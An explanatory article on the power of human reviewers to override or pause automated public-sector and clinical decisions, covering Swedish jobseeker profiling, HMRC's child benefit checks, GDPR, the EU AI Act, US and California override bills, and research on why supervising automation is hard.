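# Human override and pause rights for reviewers of automated decisions

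## What overriding and pausing an automated decision involve

Human override and pause rights let staff reject an automated system's recommendation or decision in a single case, or stop the system altogether. They matter a great deal in public administration, where software helps sort jobseekers, benefit claims and criminal suspects, but a member of staff usually makes or confirms the final decision. Employment services adopted such tools early. US agencies began to profile jobseekers statistically in the 1990s, and by 2019 roughly a third of OECD countries did so, according to *Prediction versus Discretion* (Rambjer, 2025). Agencies rely on staff to catch the software's mistakes. Whether staff can do so, particularly without seeing how the software reached its answer, depends on who has access to which information and who is allowed to act on it.

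In 2020 the Swedish Public Employment Service launched Prepare and Match, a programme in which outside providers coach and train jobseekers. Jobseekers register online and book a remote meeting. A neural network trained on 1.1 million past profiles then uses 26 pieces of information, such as age, education and the unemployment rate in the person's postal area, to score their chance of finding work within six months. The system compares this score, which the caseworker never sees, with a cutoff that shifts with the length of unemployment, and puts the jobseeker in one of three categories: too near the job market, suitable for the programme, or too far away. According to *Too Far Away from the Job Market*, a linguistic study of the agency's decision letters, the caseworker sees the category and a ranked list of ten factors.

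Agreeing with the tool takes a caseworker less work than overriding it. When the caseworker agrees, the software fills in the reasons for the decision from a template, and caseworkers are told not to edit them. To give a jobseeker a place on the programme despite a "no", the caseworker must contact a special working group inside the agency, which rarely grants exceptions. To keep someone out despite a "yes", caseworkers in 2022 had to record a reason, either from a preset list or in their own words. They could also correct the jobseeker's details and run the tool again.

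The caseworker is a *reviewer*, a member of staff who must confirm, change or reject an automated output before or after it takes effect. The category is an *opaque output*, meaning a score, category or recommendation produced in a way the reviewer cannot inspect. Giving a jobseeker a place against the recommendation is an *override*, which replaces the output with a different decision in one case. A *pause* halts the system for all cases or a class of cases because someone suspects a systematic fault. Frontline staff have *stop-the-line authority* if they may pause a whole process without prior approval or reprisal. Neither Rambjer nor the study of the letters mentions this power for Swedish caseworkers.

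Complexity is only one of several causes of opacity. Few people could follow the Swedish network's arithmetic, but the agency also hides the score, which would be simple to show. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment offices used a far simpler tool, with fixed rules that scored the answers to 24 questions. The labour ministry refused to disclose the rules until an administrative court ruled against it in 2016, as Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska recount in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025) note in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* that agencies often cite fraud prevention or commercial secrecy to justify such refusals.

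### Advice, default, or already in effect

How hard an override is depends on what happens if the reviewer does nothing. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares a person to a gate when the process needs their approval, and to a switch when the process runs without it and they can only interrupt.

When the system's output is advice, the reviewer is a gate, because no decision exists until a person makes one. To override the advice, the reviewer only has to form their own judgement and enter a different decision on the form. The Swedish tool formally fits this category, but its advice is closer to a default because a caseworker must petition a working group to depart from it. Baum and Laux add that a person who clicks "approve" on every case without judging any of them is still a gate but provides no oversight.

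Where the output is a default, it stands unless somebody changes it. In the Polish system, the software assigned a profile, which the counsellor could change by typing a justification. Some systems also allow a short time for a veto before they act, so the reviewer has to notice the problem and respond in time. Doing nothing counts as consent, whether the reviewer agreed with the output or was distracted.

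Sometimes an automated output takes effect before a person looks at it. In August 2025 HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, began a large-scale check of child benefit claims against Home Office travel records, looking for families who had left the country. It suspended 23,794 claims at the outset. The National Audit Office (NAO), which audits UK public spending, reported in *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud* that HMRC had confirmed 59% of them, about 14,000, as eligible by April 2026. Overriding a decision in this arrangement means reversing something that has already happened. Someone, often the person harmed, has to bring the case to a reviewer, who then has to restore the payment. HMRC could not tell the NAO how long that took on average.

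Baum and Laux hold that review after the event can change only how the system behaves in future. That seems slightly too strict for money, which an agency can pay back, although the family will still have spent weeks without it. HMRC later promised to give flagged families a month to confirm that they still lived in the country before it suspended payments, according to *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit*, an article on the news site The Detail. A check at that point can still prevent the harm.

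### One case or the whole system

Overriding a decision requires evidence about that case. A Swedish caseworker who learns that a jobseeker starts work next month, for example, has enough to depart from the tool's recommendation, even if the tool is right about everyone else. Pausing the system requires evidence that it makes mistakes more often, or for different people, than the agency accepted when it switched the system on.

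One wrong output is not evidence of that kind. By the Swedish agency's own figures, the tool in use in 2022 classified 68% of outcomes correctly, against 57% for random classification. A caseworker should therefore expect a wrong prediction in about one case in three with nothing broken at all. (The agency updated the algorithm in April 2023 because it performed poorly.)

It is hard for a single caseworker to see patterns in a system's errors. Suppose a fault raised the share of wrong outputs from 32% to 42%. Over 50 cases, a caseworker who could recognise every error would count about 21 instead of 16, and chance alone commonly moves such a count by three or so. The same shift would be unmistakable across all 130,705 decisions in Rambjer's 2022 data, which 892 caseworkers handled at roughly 147 each. Real caseworkers would find the shift even harder to detect, because they rarely learn what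 happened to the jobseekers whose cases they handled. A follow-up meeting goes to a more or less random colleague, and jobseekers who join a programme move to a local office.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, separate real-time oversight, which corrects single outputs, from systemic oversight, in which people such as developers watch aggregate figures over days or weeks and recalibrate or redesign the system. Overrides of single outputs can still inform a decision to pause the system if somebody collects them. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) suggest in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that, for a tool that ranks university applicants, it might be enough for the reviewer to be able to disregard an output and report the problem to the system's provider.

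HMRC used both powers. Reinstating one family's child benefit was an override. According to the NAO's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), HMRC also paused new enquiries after October 2025 to deal with emerging problems, then began a second rollout in March 2026 under closer control, which it called "hypercare". The pause did not restore payments that were already suspended, so HMRC had to reinstate those separately. It told the NAO that around 40% of eligible claimants had their payments restored automatically by mid-November. A pause also stops correct outputs along with wrong ones, and HMRC put the gross savings from the same 23,794 enquiries at £60 million.

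### Four conditions for effective oversight

A reviewer can have a power on paper without being able to use it. Sterz and colleagues treat oversight as a way to reduce risk, and define an effective overseer as someone with *causal power* (an action that would make a relevant difference), *epistemic access* (enough knowledge of the situation to choose that action), *self-control* (the ability to decide on it and carry it through) and *fitting intentions* (the wish to do the job properly). The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, restated these four conditions in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) as means to intervene, access to relevant information, agency, and fitting intentions. Any of them can be missing in the Swedish case.

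A procedure can offer a way to intervene that fails in practice. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-option" for a choice that makes no real difference, such as a broken stop button, and distinguish it from a choice that is real but unattractive. The Swedish working group falls somewhere in between, because it can approve requests but seldom does, and some caseworkers are reluctant to ask. Forms can also limit intervention. In *The Swedish Public Employment Service is criticised for shortcomings*, Sweden's Parliamentary Ombudsman objected that a different form at the same agency, used to remove jobseekers from the register, made officers pick one of eight preset justifications and allowed free text only as a supplement.

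A caseworker who sees "too near" cannot tell a jobseeker just past the cutoff from one far beyond it. The listed factors are of limited help because they don't show which way each one moved the estimate. *Too Far Away from the Job Market* gives the example of a 50-year-old, two weeks out of work, whom the system rates too near the job market. The letter can list age among the reasons even though age moved the estimate in the opposite direction.

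A caseworker can still override an opaque tool, because talking to the jobseeker may reveal facts the tool never had, such as the job that starts next month. Overriding is riskier when it rests on facts the tool has already used. Suppose a caseworker thinks a jobseeker with a history of unemployment should get more support. The agency publishes the tool's inputs, so the caseworker can find out that the tool uses that history, but not how much weight it had in this case. Adjusting for it again may make the decision worse.

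The EDPS changed the meaning of the condition it calls agency. Sterz and colleagues meant mostly a person's state of mind, and their examples of lost self-control include boredom and severe lack of sleep. The EDPS means whether the reviewer feels free to disagree, since staff may hold back for fear that the recommendation will prove right. This is probably the more useful reading for office work. Swedish caseworkers have instructions to follow the recommendation in most cases, and they can feel bound by those instructions even when fully alert.

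Reviewers may stop trying to correct errors without meaning any harm. The Swedish agency sets its cutoffs partly to keep enrolment within volume goals tied to its budget. A caseworker who has adopted those goals may do the job well by the agency's standards but not look for people whom the tool wrongly excluded. Sterz and colleagues also suspect that some people let a wrong output stand because they would have to file a report after overriding it and expect to have no good explanation.

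These conditions are a definition rather than a finding, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much of each is enough. They are mainly useful for diagnosing problems. For example, if the working group refuses nearly every request, training caseworkers to spot errors will change little. On this account, a reviewer who lacks causal power, epistemic access or self-control is also not morally responsible for the error. Lawyers have a related standard, *meaningful human involvement*, which separates real review from token approval and usually requires competence, information and authority to change the outcome.

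*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on an automated output, or on the absence of an alert, instead of looking for evidence oneself. In an experiment described by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system and were significantly less accurate when the suggestion was wrong.

*Automation surprise* occurs when automation does something its operator did not expect and cannot immediately explain. Before two fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019, flight-control software unexpectedly pushed the plane's nose down, and the pilots struggled to override it.

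*Out-of-the-loop performance decline* means that people respond more slowly and less well when they must take over a task from automation. The pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009, had relied on automated systems and were poorly prepared to fly by hand when those systems failed.

### What each kind of evidence can answer

Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, 100 of them wrong, and reviewers change 60 of the 1,000. The *override rate*, the share of outputs that reviewers change, is 6% whether they review well or badly. If all 60 changes correct wrong outputs, the *detection rate*, the share of wrong outputs that reviewers correctly override, is 60%. If reviewers change only correct outputs, the detection rate is zero, and each change is a *false override*, which replaces a correct output with a wrong decision.

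Override rates are fairly easy to get because software can log every change. Detection rates are harder to measure because often nobody knows which outputs were wrong. For example, once a jobseeker has joined a programme, no one can observe whether that person would have found work without it, which economists call the selective labels problem. Experimenters avoid this problem by planting errors, but this makes the setting artificial. No single kind of evidence is therefore enough to show whether reviewers can do what agencies ask of them.

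| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Legal texts and official guidance | What may a reviewer do, and what must the agency provide? | Whether staff use the power |
| Theory of supervision | Why would a person miss a machine's errors, and when does an override improve on the output? | How often either happens |
| Simulator experiments | How do operators respond when automation fails on cue? | Whether office staff respond alike |
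| Accident investigations and pilots' reports | What happened when real automation misled its operators? | How common such failures are |
| Experiments with reviewers | What share of known errors do people catch, and how many correct outputs do they spoil? | The effect of real caseloads and managers |
| Override records | How often do staff change outputs, and in which direction? | Usually, which changes were right |
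| Interviews and observation | Why do staff accept or reject an output? | How many colleagues do the same |
| Histories of faulty systems | Who stopped the system, on what evidence, and how late? | Faults that nobody noticed |
| Tests of remedies | Does a new procedure, screen or training course improve review? | Whether the gain lasts in daily use |

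## What laws and official guidance let reviewers do

Laws on automated decisions mostly give rights to the person affected by a decision and put duties on the organisation that makes it. Reviewers serve as a safeguard for that person, but few texts specify what reviewers may do. The texts are evidence of what an agency must permit or provide, but they can't show whether caseworkers use it.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) sorts 41 laws, bills, guidance documents, manuals and court rulings from around the world on human oversight by their central principle. Twenty, all laws or bills, restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. Fourteen stress human discretion, meaning that staff may depart from the algorithm's output. Seven require human input to be "meaningful".

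These counts depend a good deal on how Green gathered the documents. Ten of the 14 discretion documents concern US risk assessments that Green picked because they were controversial. These are the scores that courts use for defendants and a tool that Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses to screen reports of child neglect. Only four of the other 31 documents rest on discretion. The survey is also older than the final text of the EU's AI Act and the UK's current rules.

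Vendors, agencies and courts often defend a tool by pointing to people's discretion to override it. Northpointe, which developed the COMPAS risk score for defendants, wrote that it wanted staff to use their professional judgement and override the computed risk where appropriate. Allegheny County stressed that its supervisors had "full discretion" over which calls to investigate. The supreme courts of Indiana (2010) and Wisconsin (2016) accepted risk scores in sentencing because judges decide how much weight to give them. Green objects that such assurances make it easier to adopt faulty tools and let agencies and vendors shift the blame for errors onto the staff who use the tools.

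### How much human involvement counts

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects for them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand that a human step in and can contest the decision. The legal authorisation exception probably matters most to public bodies, and the authorising law must contain suitable safeguards.

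Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Read literally, that excludes any decision a caseworker confirms with a click, even if the caseworker never looks at the case. Green points out that this gives organisations a reason to add a rubber stamp. The Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of Europe's privacy regulators, tried to close this gap in 2018 with guidance under which oversight has to be more than "just a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office likewise holds that a decision stays within Article 22 if a human has merely "rubber-stamped" it.

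Green found three recurring elements in the seven documents that ask for meaningful input. Reviewers must be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it reaches its outputs, and weigh all the relevant information instead of depending on the algorithm. None of the documents defines these elements precisely, so a regulator could plausibly call the Swedish caseworkers' review, with its hidden score and its working group for exceptions, either meaningful or token.

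If a review is found to be token, the law treats the decision as automated, but the reviewer gains no new power. The agency can respond by making the review real or by relying on a law that authorises the automation.

The Court of Justice of the European Union also widened the scope of Article 22 in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA calculated a score and a bank decided on the loan, so a person could have been involved between the score and the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Swedish caseworkers, who are instructed to follow their tool in most cases, seem to draw strongly on its output. But the case involved a score passed from one company to another, and it is less clear how far the ruling applies within a single agency.

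### The UK's statutory test

Since February 2026 the UK has had its own version of these rules in Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, which the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added. Under Article 22A, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. The phrase "meaningful human involvement" comes from regulators' guidance, and the statute doesn't list what makes involvement meaningful.

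Failing the test also matters less than it did. Article 22B keeps a near-ban on solely automated decisions only where they use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. An organisation may fully automate other significant decisions if it provides the safeguards in Article 22C. It must inform people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The older rule gave agencies a strong reason to involve a reviewer before making a decision, but they can now more easily wait until someone complains.

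Many laws offer review on request. As Green points out, this makes people who have already been harmed responsible for seeking a remedy, and many of them lack the means or don't know they can seek one. The families who lost child benefit in HMRC's travel-data check were in much the same position, however the law classifies that check.

Article 22D lets the Secretary of State make regulations that describe when human involvement does, or does not, count as meaningful. Ministers could use this power to set a demanding standard for caseworkers or to declare a fairly limited review sufficient, subject to Parliament's approval.

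### A duty to inquire into the advice

Articles 22A to 22D do not apply once a person is meaningfully involved in a decision, so they do not cover most software that only advises. An older rule of English public law, the Tameside duty, may fill part of this gap. It requires public decision-makers to ask the right question and take reasonable steps to obtain the information needed to answer it. Lord Diplock set out this test for ministers' decisions in a 1976 dispute between the education secretary and Tameside council over the reorganisation of local schools.

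The duty to take reasonable steps to become informed arguably extends to algorithmic advice, because an official who adopts a risk score is still the person exercising the power. An official who doesn't know what the score measures, how often it is wrong or which facts it leaves out may not have met that duty. On this view, an opaque output is a legal problem even when the reviewer has full authority to reject it. The duty also applies whether or not a decision is "solely" automated, a distinction that agencies can manipulate by adding a signature.

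Courts apply the duty lightly, generally letting the public body decide how much inquiry is enough and intervening only if no reasonable body could have been satisfied with the information it had. An agency could probably answer many challenges by showing that its analysts had tested the tool, even if the caseworker never saw the results. The person affected also has to bring the case. A caseworker could cite the duty when asking a manager for error rates, but has no direct right to get them.

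The Court of Appeal considered a related issue in 2020, when Ed Bridges challenged South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition. The court applied the duty of public bodies to consider equality, rather than Tameside. It held that the police had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex, partly because the manufacturer kept details of its training data confidential. An officer checked each match before anyone acted on it, but the court did not accept that this was enough to meet the duty. The ruling supports the view that having a human reviewer doesn't excuse an agency from examining its software, but it doesn't establish what each reviewer must know.

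### Override and stop in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act is much more specific about the reviewer's powers. It applies its strictest duties to "high-risk" systems, which include many that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits and services. It divides those duties between the *provider*, which develops the system, and the *deployer*, which uses it.

Article 14 requires the provider to supply a system designed so that the people assigned to oversee it can, "as appropriate and proportionate", understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of automation bias. Article 14(4)(d) adds the ability to decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Article 14(4)(e) adds the ability to halt the system in a safe state through a "stop" button or similar procedure, though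 the Act does not say what a safe state would be for something like benefit payments.

Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The two articles have to work together, because a caseworker can stop the system or override an output only if the provider's software allows it and the deployer permits it. The Act doesn't define how much authority is "necessary", so an agency might argue that a caseworker needs authority over single cases and only a senior manager needs authority over the whole system. The wording also leaves it unclear whether pressing "stop" must halt the system for everyone. For some tools, a button that ends the process for one case would probably count as a "similar procedure".

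The clearest duty to pause falls on the organisation. Under Article 26(5), a deployer that has reason to think the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, even when used according to its instructions, must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. A reviewer may trigger this duty indirectly by collecting a series of suspicious outputs and sending them to a manager, although the organisation still decides whether the evidence is good enough.

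The Act requires a second reviewer only for remote biometric identification systems, such as facial recognition. Under Article 14(5), at least two competent people must separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it. This requirement does not apply in policing, migration, border control and asylum, the areas where a false match can do the most damage, if it is disproportionate under national or EU law.

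An agency still has these duties when a person signs the decision. In draft guidelines of May 2026, the European Commission took the position that human involvement does not remove a system's high-risk status. The Act's structure supports this, because it classifies systems by their intended purpose, and a tool for assessing eligibility has that purpose whether it decides or advises. Article 6(3) exempts some systems that don't materially influence a decision, for example because they only carry out a narrow procedural task, but a listed system that profiles people never qualifies. The Act also requires human oversight because a system is high-risk, so it would be circular for that oversight to remove the high-risk status.

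None of this binds agencies yet. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as benefits and employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as machinery. Each member state decides to what extent its public authorities can be fined.

The EU AI Act gives overseers little personal protection. Article 87 extends the EU's whistleblower rules to people who report breaches of the Act, so a caseworker who reports that the agency has disabled the override function could rely on those rules. A caseworker who only overrides more outputs than a manager likes has not reported a breach, and would have to rely on ordinary employment law.

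### The European regulator's checklist

The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, from May 2026, comes closest to giving frontline staff the power to pause a system. Where operators have authority to intervene, it calls for a formal mechanism that lets them use "stop-the-line" authority to pause or halt the entire system when they suspect a systemic problem, "without risk of reprisal or adverse consequences". Suspicion is enough, which matters because a single reviewer can rarely prove a systemic fault. However, the wording does not expressly rule out prior approval, so an institution could meet this item and still require staff to ask a manager first.

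The checklist covers individual overrides in similar detail. The operator's task description should state explicitly that they can override the system, and the override button should be easy to reach. Operators should have a maximum workload for each shift and no other tasks while they review. They should also get a plain-language summary of the system's logic, or of the reasoning in each case, along with a confidence score.

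The EDPS checklist calls for a formal procedure for disagreements between a human and a "high-confidence" system, with a tie-breaker and, where necessary, escalation to senior management. This might catch careless overrides, but it might also weaken the reviewer's power by turning their decision into a request, much as the Swedish working group does. Whether operators can really override the system then depends on who prevails in a tie, which the checklist leaves to the institution.

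The EDPS also wants institutions to log and analyse every override, and suggests error detection and override frequency as performance measures. It treats a need for frequent intervention as a sign that the system isn't fit for use, and says such a system should stay out of production until someone has dealt with the risks. A rising override rate could therefore be evidence that the software is unfit, though a manager might just as easily blame the staff.

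The EDPS checklist is advisory and creates no enforceable right. The EDPS wrote it for the EU's own institutions, not national agencies, as a self-assessment tool "not designed to be used as a formal compliance assessment tool". An employee who is penalised for pausing an automated system cannot sue on the grounds that their employer failed to meet an item on the checklist.

### Protecting the person who overrides

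US legislators have tried to create an enforceable protection for health workers. Hospitals increasingly use *clinical decision support systems*, software that recommends a diagnosis or treatment or predicts how a patient will fare. Nurses and doctors review the output. Liz Ortega, a member of the California State Assembly, told Capitol Weekly that staff face a "double bind" because they risk blame if they follow a wrong output and retaliation if they override it.

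Senator Ed Markey introduced the *Right to Override Act* in the U.S. Senate in October 2025. The bill would require employers to let health professionals override an automated system's output in good time when they judge this appropriate for the patient or when the law requires it. Employers could not punish them for doing so, even by less obvious means such as a heavier work schedule, a poor performance review or a missed promotion. Workers could sue in federal court, where statutory damages would be $5,000 to $20,000 for each adverse action. The Labor Department could also impose penalties of up to $76,987 per violation, or ten times that for repeat violations.

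The Senate bill would cover government employers and protect people who decide on coverage for a health plan. Like benefits caseworkers, these people apply rules to a file, with software proposing the answer. But the bill would not protect a caseworker who is not a licensed health professional and does not work on health coverage.

The bill would also bar employers from sharing override data on an identifiable professional, except to explain a decision to a patient or in certain legal proceedings. Employers could still study how the software performs. The EDPS focuses instead on having overrides logged and agreement rates between operators documented. An agency could meet both aims by studying overrides by type of case and hiding the names, though concealing identities may be difficult in an office with only four reviewers. To address recurrent errors, the bill provides for staff feedback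 and a committee that would meet quarterly and have at least as many non-managers as managers. The committee could recommend improvements but could not halt the system.

California came closer to enacting such a law. GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026) reproduces the final text of Ortega's bill, which would have barred employers from retaliating against a care worker "based solely on" the worker's overriding or relying on an output. The worker would still have had to meet the standard of care and follow the employer's written policies, but the employer could not have used a policy forbidding overrides to justify retaliation. Workers could have complained to the state's Labor Commissioner, who could have investigated, ordered temporary relief and issued citations.

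The word "solely" is a problem here too, because an employer who disciplines a nurse for an override can usually find a second reason, such as a late chart or a breach of procedure. The commissioner would have had to work out which reason was real.

Under a separate clause, if a system harmed a patient, its developer or the hospital could not have escaped liability by arguing that a worker had failed to override the output. They could still have presented evidence about other people's share of the fault. The clause addresses part of Green's worry about blame, because it would have stopped companies from using the existence of a reviewer as a complete defence.

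The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2575* (2026) lost its disclosure requirements before the final text. The 18 June version would have let staff request a summary of how a system generates its outputs, how its makers validated it and what its known limitations are. An earlier version would have required facilities to disclose such details without being asked and to tell workers of their authority to override. In an analysis of one such version, the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) noted that a facility's failure to disclose would also have counted as unfair competition. The final text would have protected a nurse who rejected an opaque output, but it contained none of these duties.

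On 28 August the state Senate refused to pass AB 2575, with 18 votes in favour, 10 against and 12 members not voting, according to LegiScan's *CA AB2575* (2026). The bill passed three days later. Hospitals had lobbied against it. In *Vote NO on AB 2575*, a letter to senators dated 18 August, the California Hospital Association (2026) argued that providers use AI to assist care, not to make care decisions. On its summary page, *AB 2575 (Ortega, D-Hayward)*, the association objects that the bill would have prevented hospitals from acting against a worker who overrode the software "even when a patient is harmed". This overstates the bill's effect, because the final text kept the duty to meet the standard of care, so a hospital could still have disciplined a nurse for a negligent decision.

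Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 30 September 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) reports his objection that the retaliation rules would have the Labor Commissioner decide questions about clinical standards beyond that office's expertise. The drafters had anticipated this objection, and the final text did not require the commissioner to determine whether a worker had met the standard of care. The objection still has some force, because a hospital would often claim that it had punished bad care, not the override, and that claim is hard to assess without some view of the care. Newsom gave no reason for rejecting the separate clause on liability.

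On the same day, Newsom signed AB 1979, which requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to preserve a clinician's independent judgement when decision support informs care. It also bars AI from independently performing functions that the law reserves for licensed staff. Assemblymember Bonta, who wrote the bill, said in a press release from the union National Nurses United that it aims to ensure professionals "retain the ability to exercise professional judgment". But California has not enacted AB 2575's remedy for a nurse whose manager punishes her for using that judgement. Unions got seven of the nine AI bills they had pushed for that year, according to *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026). The two that failed were both meant to protect health workers.

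### Who holds each power

| Text and status | Who holds the power | Over what | Protection for the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, in force | The person affected, who can often demand a human review | One solely automated decision | None specific |
| UK GDPR Articles 22A–22D, in force | The person affected, who can demand a human review | One significant decision without meaningful human involvement | None specific |
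| Tameside duty, in force; its reach to software advice is an argument | The person affected, who can challenge the public body in court | A decision made without reasonable inquiry | None |
| AI Act Article 14(4)(d), postponed | Overseers whom the deployer assigns | One output | Whistleblower rules, for reports of breaches only |
| AI Act Article 14(4)(e), postponed | Overseers whom the deployer assigns | The system's operation | Whistleblower rules, for reports of breaches only |
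| AI Act Article 26(5), postponed | The deployer, which must suspend use | The whole system | Whistleblower rules, for reports of breaches only |
| EDPS checklist, advisory | Operators in EU institutions | One output or the entire system | Freedom from reprisal for stopping the system, but not enforceable |
| Right to Override Act, a bill | Health professionals | One output | Ban on punishment, with penalties and a right to sue |
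| California AB 2575, vetoed | Workers in direct patient care | One output | Would have allowed complaints to the Labor Commissioner |
| California AB 1979, signed | Licensed clinicians | Their own clinical judgement | Facility must take reasonable steps to preserve that judgement |

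## Why supervising automation is hard, and when an override helps

Under the AI Act, overseers are supposed to catch and correct a system's mistakes. Researchers who study control rooms and cockpits have argued for decades that even skilled, conscientious people find this hard, because automation changes the work left to them. Their theory is based on plant operators and pilots, though, and parts of it apply poorly to a caseworker reviewing files. Reviewers can also introduce errors by reversing correct outputs. One who does this often can leave an agency with more wrong decisions than the software would have made alone, even after catching some of its mistakes.

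### Bainbridge's ironies

The standard argument for why supervising automation is hard comes from Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants. Bainbridge wrote that designers tend to see the operator as unreliable and inefficient, so they automate as much as they can and leave the operator whatever they could not work out how to automate. The operator then has to watch the automation and, when it fails, take over or call someone more experienced.

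Taking over requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, but after a long spell of monitoring, the same operator overshoots and has to correct, as an inexperienced one would. They can then no longer easily tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault or from their own clumsy correction. Knowledge fades too, because people quickly recall only what they use often. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would never acquire. Operators also have to take over when something has already gone wrong, which calls for more skill than an ordinary shift.

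In experiments from around 1950 cited by Bainbridge, even highly motivated people could not watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if little happened on it. Operators therefore need an alarm to alert them to problems, and somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, since people can write down numbers without taking them in.

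Bainbridge thought it a more serious irony that a plant installs a computer because it controls the process better than the operator does, then asks the operator to check the computer. The computer weighs more factors than a person can, and faster, so nobody can verify its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. But if the plant automated the decisions because human judgement was not good enough, that judgement is a poor standard for checking them, and Bainbridge called the monitoring "an impossible task".

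Her partial remedy was to have the computer make decisions using methods and a speed that the operator can follow, even if other methods would be more efficient. Otherwise, an operator who disagrees with a decision can't trace the computer's steps back to where the disagreement begins. Reviewers of opaque outputs have the same problem. A Swedish caseworker who thinks that "too far away" is wrong can't tell whether the tool lacked a fact, misread one or weighed it differently.

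An organisation also cannot save money by giving the monitoring to unskilled staff because, as *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates the point, they would not know what they were looking at or for. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely get to practise. Bauer's *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) similarly claims that the ability to override, which Article 14 of the AI Act calls for, "decays precisely when the system is good". Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, assumes this in a mathematical model of liability and did not measure it.

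*Ironies of Automation* is an argument supported by a few earlier studies, and it gives no estimate of how often operators fail. Some of its evidence also suggests that operators are not always passive. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present on the night shift to stop the operators from switching the process to manual.

### Automation surprise and mode awareness

Cockpit automation is also harder to supervise because it has many *modes*, settings that change how the system responds to the same input. The same dial might set a rate of descent in one mode and an angle of descent in another. *Mode awareness* means knowing which mode the automation is in and what it will do next. Pilots can lose this awareness without touching anything, because the system may change modes by itself in response to flight conditions, an earlier input or a built-in safety limit.

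Automation can surprise the people supervising it, as Sarter, Woods and Billings (1997) describe in their handbook account, *Automation surprises*. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, set out the usual sequence in aviation. A pilot makes a wrong entry or the system changes mode unnoticed, so the automation is set to do something the crew doesn't expect. The flight looks normal for a while, then the aircraft does something odd, such as flying straight through the altitude at which it should have levelled off. Crews mostly discover the mismatch from the aircraft's movement rather than the displays, which can leave them little time to recover.

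Woods and Sarter found the risk greatest when automation acts without an immediate instruction, its users don't fully understand it, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. The crew needs more information as a situation becomes more unusual or hurried, so a clumsy interface takes up most of their attention when they can least spare it. Woods and Sarter paraphrased training managers as saying that "the most important thing to learn is when to click it off".

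Woods and Sarter drew on surveys, incident reports and simulator studies. They stress that most of these breakdowns do no harm because experienced crews work around them. They attribute the breakdowns to poor coordination between pilot and machine rather than to either one alone, so better feedback may help more than telling pilots to be careful.

Office software can have something like modes. The Swedish tool's cutoff shifts with the length of unemployment, so a jobseeker may change category between two meetings even though little else about them has changed. A caseworker who has forgotten this rule could mistake the new category for an error, or dismiss a real error as the effect of the rule.

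A pilot eventually notices a mismatch because the plane does something unexpected, but a caseworker has no comparable signal. If the tool wrongly excludes a jobseeker, the letter goes out and the file closes just as they would after a correct decision. Any surprise comes later, perhaps as a complaint to a colleague. Caseworkers may therefore be surprised less often than pilots, because weak feedback keeps errors hidden for longer.

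### How attention drifts

Operators can also miss errors that are in plain view. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews experiments on complacency and automation bias, two problems that researchers had usually studied separately. Complacency means checking automation less than the situation calls for, and it appears when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. Automation bias mostly concerns decision aids.

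Parasuraman and Manzey attribute both automation complacency and automation bias to the way people divide their attention. Someone with several tasks shifts attention away from the one that seems to need no supervision. Usually nothing goes wrong, so the person checks it even less. Some people look at evidence that contradicts the software but don't take it in. Agencies may therefore fail to improve review by showing staff more information, since a reviewer can open every page of a file and still miss the fact that matters.

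On this account, complacency is a sensible use of limited time, not laziness. Reviewers shift their attention away from a source that is nearly always right, and this goes wrong only in the rare cases they are there to catch. A busy caseworker who approves forty good recommendations in a row has correctly learned that the tool is usually right.

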